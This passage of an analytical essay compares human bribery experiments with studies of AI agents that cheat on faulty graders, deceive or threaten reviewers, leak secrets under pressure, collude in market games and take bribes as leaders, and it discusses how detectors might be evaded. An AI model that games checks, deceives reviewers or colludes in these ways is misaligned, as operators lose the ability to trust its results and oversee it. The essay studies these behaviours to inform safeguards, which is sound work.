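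Vaid compares the accepted label to a social norm, since people also break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. But the approval came from an automatic check that the operator had presumably set up, so an agent may have been working out what the operator would tolerate and paying little attention to its teammates. The operator has to keep bad examples out of sight if agents are following the group, but has to fix the check if they are following that instead.

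Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection against other agents copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the instructions for the cheat stayed visible in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them used the cheat themselves.

Seeing honest teammates fail could push an agent towards cheating. Of the agents that saw six honest submissions that the faulty test had rejected, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

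Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When the cheat was unlabelled, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the automatic check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite such a warning. In a separate experiment with unlabelled code, a second warning cut the number of cheating agents from 12 of 80 to 2. Zeng and Rudzicz's warnings about secret tools also seemed less effective once a model had accepted the first offer.

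Cheating can spread from one agent to many others. Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later, or 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task. An average over many tasks could hide a few on which nearly every agent follows the cheater.

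### Persuasion, deception and threats

The cheater in Vaid's chat posted a single endorsement, which is a weak attempt at recruitment. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) let agents argue for longer and compared honest argument with lies and threats.

They built five environments, each with an influencer and a target. In three of them, the target reviews something it has good reason to reject: a proposal that it checks against a data-protection policy, code with a security weakness, or a draft scientific report that departs from the plan its researchers had registered in advance. In the other two, the agents are equals who either negotiate a meeting time for their users, or do research side by side while the influencer tries to steer the target in an unproductive direction.

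The influencer's prompt specified which method to use. Persuasion meant arguments and framing without lies, deception meant false information, and coercion meant threats. For coercion, the influencer also had tools that could penalize the target or raise a named person's risk of harm. Smith and colleagues tested only persuasion in the research environment but all three methods in the others.

| | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
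|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approvals when the prompt assigned the method | 19 points | 31 points | 6 points |
| Rise in approvals when the influencer used the method and kept to its instructions | 18 points | 36 points | 15 points |
| Negotiations that ended with the influencer's preferred time | 36% | 70% | 54% |
| Negotiations that ended without a deal | 35% | 13% | 45% |

The first two rows combine the three review environments. When it wasn't instructed to use any of these methods, the influencer got its preferred meeting time in 2.7% of negotiations. Persuasion and coercion raised this figure a great deal, but the influencer often refused to compromise and ended up with no meeting, which cancelled most of the gain. In the research environment, the share of targets that changed direction rose by 21 points with persuasion, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to steer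 another copy of itself.

The approval figures are probably too high. Comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, while runs with influence continued after a rejection, with up to four messages from each side. A reviewer with a 5% chance of approving at each of four independent attempts would approve at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. That is 14 points higher than with a single attempt, even if persuasion had no effect. Real reviewers are likely to stand by their first answer, so the bias should be smaller, but nobody has measured it. The ranking of the three methods is more reliable because each allowed the same number of attempts.

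Deception had the largest effect but is the least like recruitment. A reviewer that passes bad code because it was deceived may still be trying to follow the rules, so an operator can't fix the problem by making it more loyal.

The methods also overlapped in practice. Although the persuasion prompt forbade invented facts, 57% of the persuasion runs in the review environments contained a false claim. The second row of the table excludes these runs and shows about the same effect, so arguments without detectable lies seem to work too. However, the graders counted a claim as false only if the documents in the environment contradicted it. In code review, influencers told to deceive often won approval by asserting things they could not have known, such as which traffic would reach the program, and reviewers then repeated these claims as fact.

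That tactic would suit the coding agent in the code-review example. It could assure the reviewer that only trusted colleagues will ever use the faulty program, without having to write any tests in return. A sensible rule would have the reviewer disregard any claim it can't check.

Threats alone seem to have had little effect. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their assessment 77% of the time. No reviewer gave a threat as a reason for approving. Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer in 98% of its runs and won approval in 18%, the same approval rate as Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats.

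Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for the approvals that did follow threats. The reviewers may have responded only to the arguments that came with the threats, or yielded to the threats and used the arguments to save face. An experimenter could tell these apart by sending one reviewer an argument with a threat and another the same argument without the threat.

Repeated requests can succeed where a single request fails. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had a peer agent ask a target agent for a secret over up to 20 rounds. The target revealed it in 66 of 152 episodes with Qwen3-32B and 146 of 238 with gpt-oss-20b, but in none of the control episodes, where the peer never asked. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found that purchasing agents running on twelve different models broke an environmental rule much more often under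 pressure from employees or after reading how another agent had fared.

### Cheating and resistance among research agents

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the first cheater or told an agent to influence others. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind did neither, and cheating started on its own in their group of 100 agents. Clark summarises what happened in *Import AI 472*.

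The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had 71 mathematics problems to solve, some of them still open. Their prompt forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit. The agents could post on a bulletin board and message each other privately, and every proof that the automatic grader accepted went into a shared library. After almost an hour, the group had solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader, and its method of exploiting the flaw spread through the library. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

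Most of the agents took no part in this. Paglieri and colleagues sorted the 100 agents into four groups:

- 9 used the trick despite the prompt.
- 5 hesitated at first and then used it.
- 24 refused and protested or reported it.
- 62 never noticed it, because the problems ran out so quickly.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 refused to use it. One filed bug reports and wrote in its research journal that it would produce no more proofs until the contest was honest again. Another protested on the public board, and a third guessed that the exercise was a test of AI behaviour and asked the organisers to take back the credit.

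In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, hundreds of agents joined and only one clearly stayed out. If Anderson's objection is right, we would expect this difference, because the library was open to all 100 agents, while the message board attracted agents that were already trying to cheat. But the two groups also ran on different models, and the mathematicians had made real progress by honest means and had a channel for complaints. Paglieri and colleagues' result also comes from a single run in which the agents could read each other's protests, so the 24 refusals were not independent decisions. Another run might produce the opposite balance.

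The protests didn't stop the cheating, because nobody was reading the complaints during the run and the agents couldn't remove false proofs from the library. Vaid suggests the warnings also failed because they came after the grader had accepted the cheats. A few of the agents that cheated also sent the organisers suggestions for fixing the flaw.

The five agents that changed their minds are the clearest recruits in the experiment, although Clark mentions no argument or offer that won them over. The cheaters made honest work less rewarding. A solved problem left the pool, so an agent could spend a long time on a real proof and lose the problem to a cheater that had spent almost none. After this happened several times, some honest agents gave up. Others saw false proofs pass the grader and enter the library, and concluded that the organisers' threat to detect cheating was a bluff.

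## The risk of being caught and punished

A threat deters the recipient by adding the term $pF$ to its inequality, where $p$ is the chance of detection and $F$ is the penalty. The mathematics agents that treated the organisers' warning as a bluff had concluded that $p$ was close to zero.

In theory, the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty are interchangeable. A 10% chance of losing 30 points and a 1% chance of losing 300 both mean an average loss of 3 points. But checks take an operator time and computing power, and announcing a huge penalty takes neither, so operators have a reason to check rarely and punish hard. Abbink and colleagues tested this combination on people in the third version of their thirty-round bribery game.

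### A 0.3% risk, thirty times over

They called this version the "sudden death" treatment. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that the pair would be expelled without pay, regardless of what the official then did for the firm. Expelled pairs stayed in their seats and filled in a questionnaire so that nobody else would notice.

Suppose that each bribe carries a chance $p$ of discovery and that the draws are independent. The chance of getting away with $n$ bribes is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one discovery is

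$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.003$ and $n = 30$, that comes to 8.6%.

A player who cared only about average earnings would still take the risk. Leaving aside the harm from other pairs, each player earns 1,080 points from thirty honest rounds and 1,440 from thirty completed bribes of 6 points. Multiplying 1,440 by the 91.4% chance of surviving to the end gives about 1,316, still well above 1,080. Abbink and colleagues calculate that bribery only had to raise earnings by 9.4% to be worth the risk, and these bribes raised them by at least 33%.

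Even so, bribery fell by about a third. The average offer was 2.93 points, compared with 4.52 in the version with the same harm but no lottery, and officials chose the corrupt option in 43% of rounds instead of 65%. Each version had only 18 pairs, so the true fall in corrupt choices could be anything from almost nothing to about 40 percentage points. Officials also rejected more offers, including generous ones, which makes sense because refusing was the only way to stay out of the lottery.

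Much of the fall came from pairs that gave up bribery almost entirely. Six of the 18 officials who faced the lottery chose the corrupt option in at most 7% of rounds. Without the lottery, even the most honest official chose it in 13%. The lottery had less effect at the other extreme, where eight officials still chose the corrupt option in at least 70% of rounds, compared with eleven without it.

After the game, Abbink and colleagues asked the players to estimate the overall chance of expulsion for nine combinations of risk and number of rounds, and paid them for accuracy. These are the correct answers.

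| Risk per round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

Players' estimates of the overall risk rose with the risk per round but changed much less with the number of rounds. Of the 27 questionnaires analyzed, 24 contained more underestimates than overestimates. Abbink and colleagues had excluded seven others from players who might have confused the risk per round with the overall risk, so the tendency to underestimate may have been even stronger.

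So the players underestimated a risk that was too small to deter someone who considered only expected earnings, yet it still deterred many of them. Perhaps they feared leaving with only a 5-mark attendance fee, when the average player took home 33 marks, more than its probability justified. If AI agents follow expected earnings more closely than students do, a rare but severe penalty could deter them less.

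Accumulated risk matters less when the penalty is a fixed fine. Ten bribes bring ten times the expected fines but also ten times the profit, so if one is worth paying, ten are too. If the penalty is expulsion, a player loses everything it has earned or could still earn, so each bribe risks more in a longer game.

Each time a pair of agents breaks the rules, the operator gets another chance to catch them, and it only has to do so once to learn that something is wrong. If the operator checks one review in ten, a reviewer that passes faulty code twenty times has an 88% chance of facing at least one check. That figure assumes the checks are independent, but an automatic monitor that doesn't recognise help with tests as a bribe will probably miss it all twenty times.

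### Who does the catching

Outside the laboratory, someone has to detect a bribe before anyone can be punished for it. Gans-Morse, Borges and colleagues (2018) reviewed 260 studies in *Reducing bureaucratic corruption* and found the most robust evidence for monitoring policies, such as audits. There was too little evidence to judge most other policies. In an Indonesian road-building project, the threat of government audits cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, but 19% of spending still went missing when an audit was certain.

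People respond to the chance of detection they expect, which may be far from the real one. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* describes a bribery game with 2,506 participants in nine countries. In one treatment, a monitor could pay 5 points to report an investor who offered a bribe, and a report had a 50% chance of costing the investor 20 points. An investor gained 5 points if a 10-point bribe went through, but a report cost the investor 10 points on average. Bribery therefore lost the investor points on average once the chance of a report exceeded 50%.

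*The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* finds that adding a monitor made investors about 10 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe, even though a selfish monitor would never report, because reporting only lost the monitor points. Investors who expected a report were about 20 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe, and after accounting for this expectation, the monitor's presence made no further difference. The experiment didn't assign these beliefs at random, so some honest investors may have just expected monitors to be honest too. Investors also misjudged which monitors would report. They thought German monitors were the most likely to, but American monitors reported more.

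The source of the threat may matter as well as its size. Serra (2008), in *Combining Top-down and Bottom-up Accountability*, compared three systems in a game where officials could demand bribes from citizens. Officials faced no monitoring in the first system and random audits in the second. In the third, citizens could report an official, and a report led to punishment with the same low probability as an audit.

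That probability was 4%. If a citizen reports a demand with probability $r$, the official's risk in the third system is $r$ times 4%, which can't exceed the risk from random audits. Officials who cared only about money should therefore have feared random audits at least as much as citizens' reports. The results of Serra (2012), as given in the lecture slides *Anti-corruption Policies*, suggest the opposite. Audits alone lowered the share of officials who demanded a bribe by 8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, while citizens' reports lowered it by 28 points (p = 0.028).

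Money can't explain the extra effect. An official may mind a complaint from the person they are exploiting more than a random audit. But with 60 officials spread over three systems, the 20-point gap between audits and reports could be partly chance. It is also unclear whether AI agents would react the same way, although some of the models Zeng and Rudzicz tested changed their answers at the mere mention of an observer.

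Choosing the monitor by election has had mixed results. Serra describes an experiment in which Ethiopian nursing students played officials who could keep resources meant for a community. Elected monitors spent more of their own money exposing officials than randomly chosen monitors did, and officials kept less. In an earlier game by Azfar and Nelson, elected monitors also worked harder than appointed ones, but the officials were no more honest.

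### Can a threat replace honesty?

Punishment might also backfire. *Understanding Corruption and Corruptibility Through Experiments* (Dušek, Ortmann and Lízal, 2005) reviews a study by Schulze and Frank at a German student film club. Each member imagined managing the club and chose a firm for a job. The honest choice cost the club 20 marks and paid the member nothing, while the most corrupt one cost the club 200 marks and paid the member 144. The researchers then drew one member's form and paid out real money based on it, so a corrupt choice could hurt the club.

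Some members also faced a known risk of losing their payment if they took a bribe. With this risk, the share who took the largest bribe fell from 28.8% to 12.6%, but the share who took no bribe also fell, from 9.4% to 0.9%. Schulze and Frank suggest that the threat of losing money weakened the members' own reasons to be honest, an effect economists call crowding out.

Dušek and colleagues doubt this explanation. An employer who threatens employees with audits might lose their loyalty, but here the threat came from the experimenters, who had no meaningful connection with the film club, so members had no obvious reason to care less about it. The penalty may instead have made the choice look like a gamble, in which a moderate bribe with a moderate risk seemed acceptable. That would be worrying for operators, because an agent told to maximise points could weigh a fine against the points it would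 gain by breaking a rule.

### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison, for AI agents, between a rule that is only stated and one that is enforced. Two agents ran rival firms that made the same two products. In each round, they chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in one product and facing little competition.

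Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules. The first had no ban on collusion. The second added a fixed ban on collusion and market division to each agent's prompt. In the third, a program without a language model checked the public market data for signs of collusion and imposed penalties. The penalties started with a warning and rose through fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with suspension from the market as a last resort. Firms could also earn credits that reduced their penalties.

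The researchers graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). These are the averages over 15 runs per cell.

| Agents | No ban | Written ban | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
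| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a ban, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with the enforced one. The written ban seemed to reduce collusion with Grok and increase it with GPT-5 Mini, but with 15 runs for each model under each condition, either change could be due to chance.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues weigh the expected penalty against the gain from colluding, as one would for people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm earns 100 points a round when it competes and 120 when it colludes. A 35% fine costs it 42 points, so the expected fine exceeds the 20-point gain if the chance of being fined is above 48%. With a 100% fine, which costs 120 points, a chance above 17% is enough. Raising the fine for repeated offences therefore lets the operator deter firms that keep colluding, even if it misses most of their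 collusion.

But the fines may not explain the whole effect. Under the enforced ban, each agent also received a notice every round that described its current status, the penalties and how to recover. The written ban included no such feedback, so a test with notices but no fines would show how much the money mattered. The detector also used specialisation and market concentration, the same measures that the researchers used to grade collusion, so firms could have learned to stay below its thresholds while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profits were 16% lower than without a ban, which suggests that competition did increase, although the fines themselves account for part of that fall.

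The written ban's failure seems to conflict with Zeng and Rudzicz's finding that a warning in the offer made most models refuse a secret tool. The results may differ because an agent can turn down the offer of a secret tool, whereas collusion in the market game develops over a series of production figures, none of which obviously breaks the rule. A bribe is also an offer the agent can turn down, so a written ban might work better against bribes than it did in the market game.

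### Deposits that go to whoever reports

An operator that can't detect collusion can pay the colluders to reveal it. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a system in which every agent pays a deposit before it starts work. If a colluder reports the others before any damage occurs, and the operator confirms the report, the reporter receives the others' deposits. With a deposit of $D$ and $n$ colluders, the reporter earns $(n-1)D$. Encryption hides the reporter's identity so that the others can't retaliate. The reporter must also stake $D$, which it loses if the report is false.

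Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten agents, which earned 100 points per task and could collude to take tasks from the others. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Without deposits, all of them colluded. With the models' randomness setting at zero, collusion stopped at a deposit of 1,000 points among Gemini agents and 2,000 among DeepSeek agents. At the highest randomness setting tested, deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 points brought collusion close to zero for all three models.

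These deposits are far below what theory requires in the worst case, where two colluders take every task. With 1,000 tasks, the required deposit could be as high as 50,000 points. The agents may have had much less to gain in practice, or they may have responded to the penalty without working out whether it was large enough, as the students in Bonn seem to have done.

The reward for reporting also mattered. Removing it raised collusion among GPT agents from 53% to 67% at a deposit of 500 points. Among DeepSeek agents without the reward, collusion fell as the deposit grew, then rose again, reaching 53% at 4,000 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that punishment alone can't keep deterring collusion. A more specific explanation may be that the stake grows with the deposit, so at 4,000 points a reporter would risk 4,000 and gain nothing. If agents expect nobody to take that risk, $p$ falls as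 $F$ rises.

The reward also tempts agents to make false accusations. If the operator accepts a false report with probability $a$, lying is profitable on average when $a(n-1)D$ is greater than $(1-a)D$, which simplifies to $a > 1/n$. Liu and colleagues rely on a large deposit to prevent this, but the deposit cancels out of the condition, so its size makes no difference. An agent that falsely claims to belong to a group of five profits on average if the operator believes more than one in five such claims.

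Rewards for reporting also worked less well than expected in an experiment with people. Dušek and colleagues describe a pricing game by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, in which groups of three could form illegal cartels. Giving reporters a share of the others' fines should in theory have prevented cartels altogether, but prices were about as high as when every cartel member faced punishment. Letting reporters off their own fines lowered prices significantly.

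Liu and colleagues also tested their deposit system on robots, where one agent offered another something close to a bribe. Language models controlled a small robot car and two robot arms that competed to pick up blocks. Without the deposit system, the agent running one arm offered the car a share of its profits if it blocked the other arm, and the car's agent started an auction between the two. With the system, the agents refused to collude, and several said they would report others for the reward. The demonstration was very small, so we can't tell from it how often such offers would occur or how reliably the system would stop them.

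### When a fine doesn't register

The threat of a penalty can deter an agent, and an agent can also learn from a fine it has received. An agent can respond to a threat without any memory, as long as the rule is in its prompt. To learn from a fine, it has to see the fine later and connect it with what it did.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made both steps easy. Their agents saw the last 30 rounds of market data, kept notes from round to round, and could read in the notices why they were in trouble. The system also penalized agents often, imposing 427 fines over 90 runs and taking action in 81 of them. The first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average, so many agents had experienced punishment and not only the threat of it.

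If the operator had only deducted the fines from profits, an agent could easily have failed to connect its lower profit with its collusion. Its profit also falls when its rival produces more, so it might have attributed the loss to its rival and continued to collude. Wiping its notes and history after each round would have had a similar effect, because every fine would have looked like the first. That would fit the results in *The Memory Curse*, where agents without memory hardly cooperated.

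A fine also works only if the agent still has something to lose. If the operator shuts a reviewer down at the end of its task and discovers the bribe a week later, it can no longer fine the reviewer. An agent that thinks it has already incurred the full penalty is just as hard to deter. A recruiter on the OpenAI agents' message board exploited this by telling a reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose. Smaller penalties that rise with each offence, and a way for the agent to earn back what it lost, give it a reason to stop after the first offence.

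The operator could give the fines a lasting effect by training the model on its record of them, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose as future work. But this training would correct only the collusion that the detector caught, so the model might learn to hide its deals better.

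## Paying the agent that hands out the fines, and making the payments public

The program that fined colluding firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market game contained no language model, so no firm could pay it to ignore collusion. An operator might still prefer to use an agent to issue fines, because a fixed program catches only the misconduct its programmer thought of. For example, in a software team, a coordinating agent might cut the computing budget of any agent that skips shared work such as documentation. An agent that skipped it could then offer the coordinator a favour in return for not cutting its budget.

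Researchers study this problem with a public-goods game in which members can also pay the leader who fines free riders.

### Leaders who can take payments

Muthukrishna's *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (2018) describes a version that he and three colleagues ran with 274 people in Canada, in groups of four to seven. Each round, every player received 10 points and the computer picked a new leader at random. In the ordinary game, the leader could fine a member or do nothing. In the bribery game, members could also offer the leader points, and the leader had to choose between accepting a member's offer, fining that member and doing nothing, so a member whose offer was accepted could not be fined. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribes.

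Players contributed 25% less when members could pay the leader, a fall of about 1.4 points out of 10. Some of that drop follows from the rules, since a point paid to the leader can't also go into the pool.

The leader's own interests help explain the rest. Each player got back $\rho$ points for every point in the pool, where $\rho$ was 0.3 or 0.6 depending on the group, while the leader gained a full point from every point received as a bribe. So a selfish leader does better by fining members who don't bribe than by fining members who don't contribute. A member who contributes all 10 points loses $10(1-\rho)$ points overall, which is 7 when $\rho$ is 0.3 and 4 when it is 0.6. The member does better by paying any smaller bribe that buys the same protection.

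On this reasoning, a more powerful leader should do more damage, because it can threaten members with larger fines. Muthukrishna and his colleagues tested this by giving some leaders fines three times as strong. These leaders' odds of accepting a bribe were about twice those of weak leaders.

They also tried two kinds of disclosure. One showed players only what the leader had contributed. The other also showed every member's contribution and bribe, without names, and what the leader had done in each case. The figures below are changes in the average contribution, in points out of 10. One standard deviation is roughly 3.3 points.

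| Return per point in the pool | Leader | Effect of allowing bribes | Effect of then showing the leader's contribution | Effect of then showing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Weak | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | Strong | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| 0.6 | Weak | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.6 | Strong | −1.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Making everything public undid most of the damage in one setting and more than half of it in two others. It made no difference where leaders were weak and the pool paid little. Muthukrishna suggests that players learn from disclosure what everybody else is doing, which helps only if they already think bribery is wrong. Disclosure "tells you the price of the bribe" if contributing pays badly and the leader can't punish much.

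That explanation is plausible, but the evidence that transparency can backfire among people is thin. Contributions fell in only one of the eight comparisons, when players saw the leader's contribution and nothing else, and the fall was about a third of a point. With around 14 groups in each setting, it could easily be chance. (Most of the players who answered a survey afterwards said they wanted disclosure. Most also wanted a game in which leaders could take bribes.)

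Another experiment supports disclosure. In *Transparency reduces bribery by shaping beliefs in a public goods experiment*, Corrado, Corrado and Marazzi let people in a public-goods game bribe a computerised bureaucrat. The players offered more bribes when they couldn't see information about corruption. Being watched presumably doesn't affect a computer, so the information must have influenced the people who offered the bribes.

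### Escaping a deserved fine, or buying off an unfair one

A leader with the power to fine can take two kinds of bribes. A driver who was speeding may pay a police officer to overlook it, which Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) call collusive bribery in *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*. A driver who wasn't speeding may pay to make a false accusation go away, which they call harassment bribery. They designed an experiment to find out which does more harm.

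Freidin and colleagues put 244 Argentine students into groups of three citizens and one official for 20 rounds. Each citizen could contribute up to 20 points to a shared pool and had 5 further points to offer the official as a bribe. An official who accepted a bribe could not punish that citizen in that round. In some groups, the official could take only as many points as the citizen had withheld from the pool, so a citizen who contributed everything was safe. In the others, the official could take everything the citizen had earned in the contribution stage. The researchers ran both versions with and without bribes.

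Contributions were similar in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, where citizens could bribe and the official's power had no such cap, they fell by almost 4 points from a baseline of about 10. These are the average number of points officials took from citizens in the two versions with bribery.

| | High contributor, no bribe offered | High contributor, bribe offered | Low contributor, no bribe offered | Low contributor, bribe offered |
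|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment capped | 1.2 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Punishment not capped | 4.5 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 3.1 |

With the cap, a citizen could avoid most punishment by either contributing or paying the official. Without it, high contributors who didn't pay still lost 4.5 points a round, while those who paid lost almost nothing. Freidin and colleagues can't tell whether officials were trying to extort bribes or to push good contributors to give even more, but a citizen has the same reason to pay in either case.

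Low contributors kept bribing under the cap, but average contributions didn't fall, because the citizens who didn't bribe contributed more. With only about 15 groups in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't prove that collusive bribery is harmless. Still, limiting a fine to the amount withheld is an easy rule for an operator to adopt, and it takes away the leader's most damaging threat.

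In both of these games, accepting a bribe restricted the leader's choices. *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis, 2026) describes a game without that restriction. In Venice, 396 students played it in 99 groups, each with three citizens and a judge. The judge decided separately which payments to accept and whom to punish. Each point the judge spent on punishment took 3 points from a citizen. Although a payment guaranteed nothing, citizens offered an average of 2.1 of the 5 points they could send. The judges accepted almost 90% of the points offered, and 47 of them never refused an offer.

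Those averages combine four versions of the game. In one, citizens saw which bribes the judge had accepted from others. In another they didn't, in a third they could buy the information for 3 points, and in a fourth they could also sit out a round. Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis compare the players' behaviour with their opinions about corruption in the country, so their figures don't show whether the extra information reduced bribery. They found that judges who took more bribes and punished more tended to think corruption was more widespread. That would fit Muthukrishna's idea that people bribe when they believe it is normal, but the judges gave their opinions after the game, so their conduct may have shaped their answers.

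### An AI leader with a budget for fines

Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games in which AI agents could pay an AI leader. Each game had five players and lasted 15 rounds, with the same leader throughout. All players in a game used the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. Every player received 10 points a round.

Baltaji and Varshney ran three kinds of game. In the first, the leader could fine members, and nobody could make payments. In the second, members could also send points to the leader or to each other, with a private note of up to 280 characters. The third added a scripted member that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point in every round. The researchers tested each kind with and without disclosure, varied the return on the pool and the leader's allowance for fines, and ran 20 games of every combination.

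All the agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings. One set of leaders had no other goal. A second set also had a responsibility to maximise their group's combined earnings, and a third set had both goals and an instruction to put the group first if the two conflicted.

In the Bonn bribery game, the official gave up 6 points to return a favour. The leader here gives up nothing in the round when it lets a free rider off, because fines come out of an allowance it can't keep. Even in the last round, a selfish leader has no reason to prefer one set of fines to another. It could fine everyone who doesn't contribute, everyone who doesn't pay it, or nobody. Selfish members who expect to be fined for not paying would pay, so a bribe can work here without gratitude or future dealings. Economic theory doesn't predict which policy a leader will choose, and the choice may depend on the model.

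A leader that looks ahead has a reason to refuse the bribe. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and a member stops contributing its 10 points, the leader loses 5 points in every later round, and a bribe of 1 point doesn't make up for that.

### What one point bought

GPT leaders fined free riders who had offered a payment much less than those who hadn't. The first two rows below show average fines in the games without disclosure or a scripted member. The last three show what a member would end up with if $\rho$ is 0.5 and a bribe costs 1 point. These totals leave out the member's share of what others contribute, which is the same in all three cases, and assume the leader doesn't fine full contributors.

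| | Leader told to maximise its own earnings | Group's earnings added | Group's earnings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fine for a free rider that offered nothing | 7.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Average fine for a free rider that offered a payment | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Left after free riding without paying | 2.3 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Left after contributing everything | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left after free riding and paying 1 point | 7.2 | 8.6 | 8.3 |

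Under a self-interested leader, bribery makes free riding more profitable than contributing. Without a bribe, a member gets 5 points back by contributing everything but keeps only 2.3 by free riding. A member that pays a 1-point bribe can contribute nothing and keep 7.2.

Under the other two kinds of leader, members did best by free riding even without a bribe. A fine deters a member from withholding all 10 points only if it exceeds $10(1-\rho)$, which is 5 points here, and these leaders fined free riders about 2 points. Bribing these leaders gained a member less than 1 point. So an instruction to look after the group made bribery less profitable mainly because it made the leader lenient towards everybody.

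These sums are only approximate, because the fines are averages over small and large allowances and over values of $\rho$ from 0.3 to 0.7. A leader may well have fined more or less than the average when $\rho$ was 0.5.

The GPT leaders also fined payers less at every level of contribution, so even members that contributed got smaller fines if they made an offer. The rules didn't limit a fine to what a member had withheld. Freidin and colleagues' officials did the most harm under that same condition, but Baltaji and Varshney don't show that any AI leader deliberately extorted payments.

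### Whether the payment caused the leniency

Members chose whether to make an offer, so the gap between 7.7 and 1.8 doesn't establish that paying reduced the fines. Free riders who paid may have differed from the others in some way that would have led to smaller fines even without the payment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that some leaders fine every free rider 9 points and others fine every free rider 1 point, whether or not they are paid. If 80% of unpaid free riding but only 10% of paid free riding happens under the harsh leaders, the average fine is 7.4 points for unpaid free riding and 1.8 for paid. The gap is almost the same as in the real data, even though no leader in this example took a bribe into account.

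Members could have sorted themselves in roughly this way. When a GPT member paid, contributed nothing and escaped a fine, it did the same in the next round 75% to 83% of the time. Payments would therefore become concentrated under lenient leaders. But free riders that paid nothing would also tend to keep free riding under lenient leaders, so this sorting probably explains only part of a gap this large. The notes may matter too, since a leader might respond to a member's excuse rather than its payment.

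With AI agents, an experimenter could easily test whether an offer changes a fine. Just before the leader sets the fine, the experimenter can copy the game, delete the offer from one copy and compare the two fines. This works because a language model, unlike a person, can repeat a decision without remembering the first time.

Baltaji and Varshney also report that members contributed 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the round after the leader turned down their offer. This is limited evidence that refusing bribes works, because many of these members had contributed little or nothing before, and a contribution of zero can only go up.

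### What changed when payments became possible

Comparisons between the three kinds of game don't have this problem, because the experimenters decided which games allowed payments. These are the average earnings of the whole group per round. A group earns 50 points if nobody contributes or pays a fine, and an average of 125 over the three values of $\rho$ if everybody contributes everything.

| Model and leader's goal | Fines only | Fines only, disclosed | Payments allowed | Payments allowed, disclosed | Scripted briber | Scripted briber, disclosed |
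|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, own earnings | 92.5 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT, group added | 84.8 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT, group first | 97.2 | 98.3 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude, own earnings | 83.3 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude, group added | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Claude, group first | 65.6 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

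Allowing payments lowered the earnings of GPT groups under every kind of leader. The drop was 5.5% to 8.4% when the payments were not made public. Among Claude groups, only those with a self-interested leader lost a significant amount.

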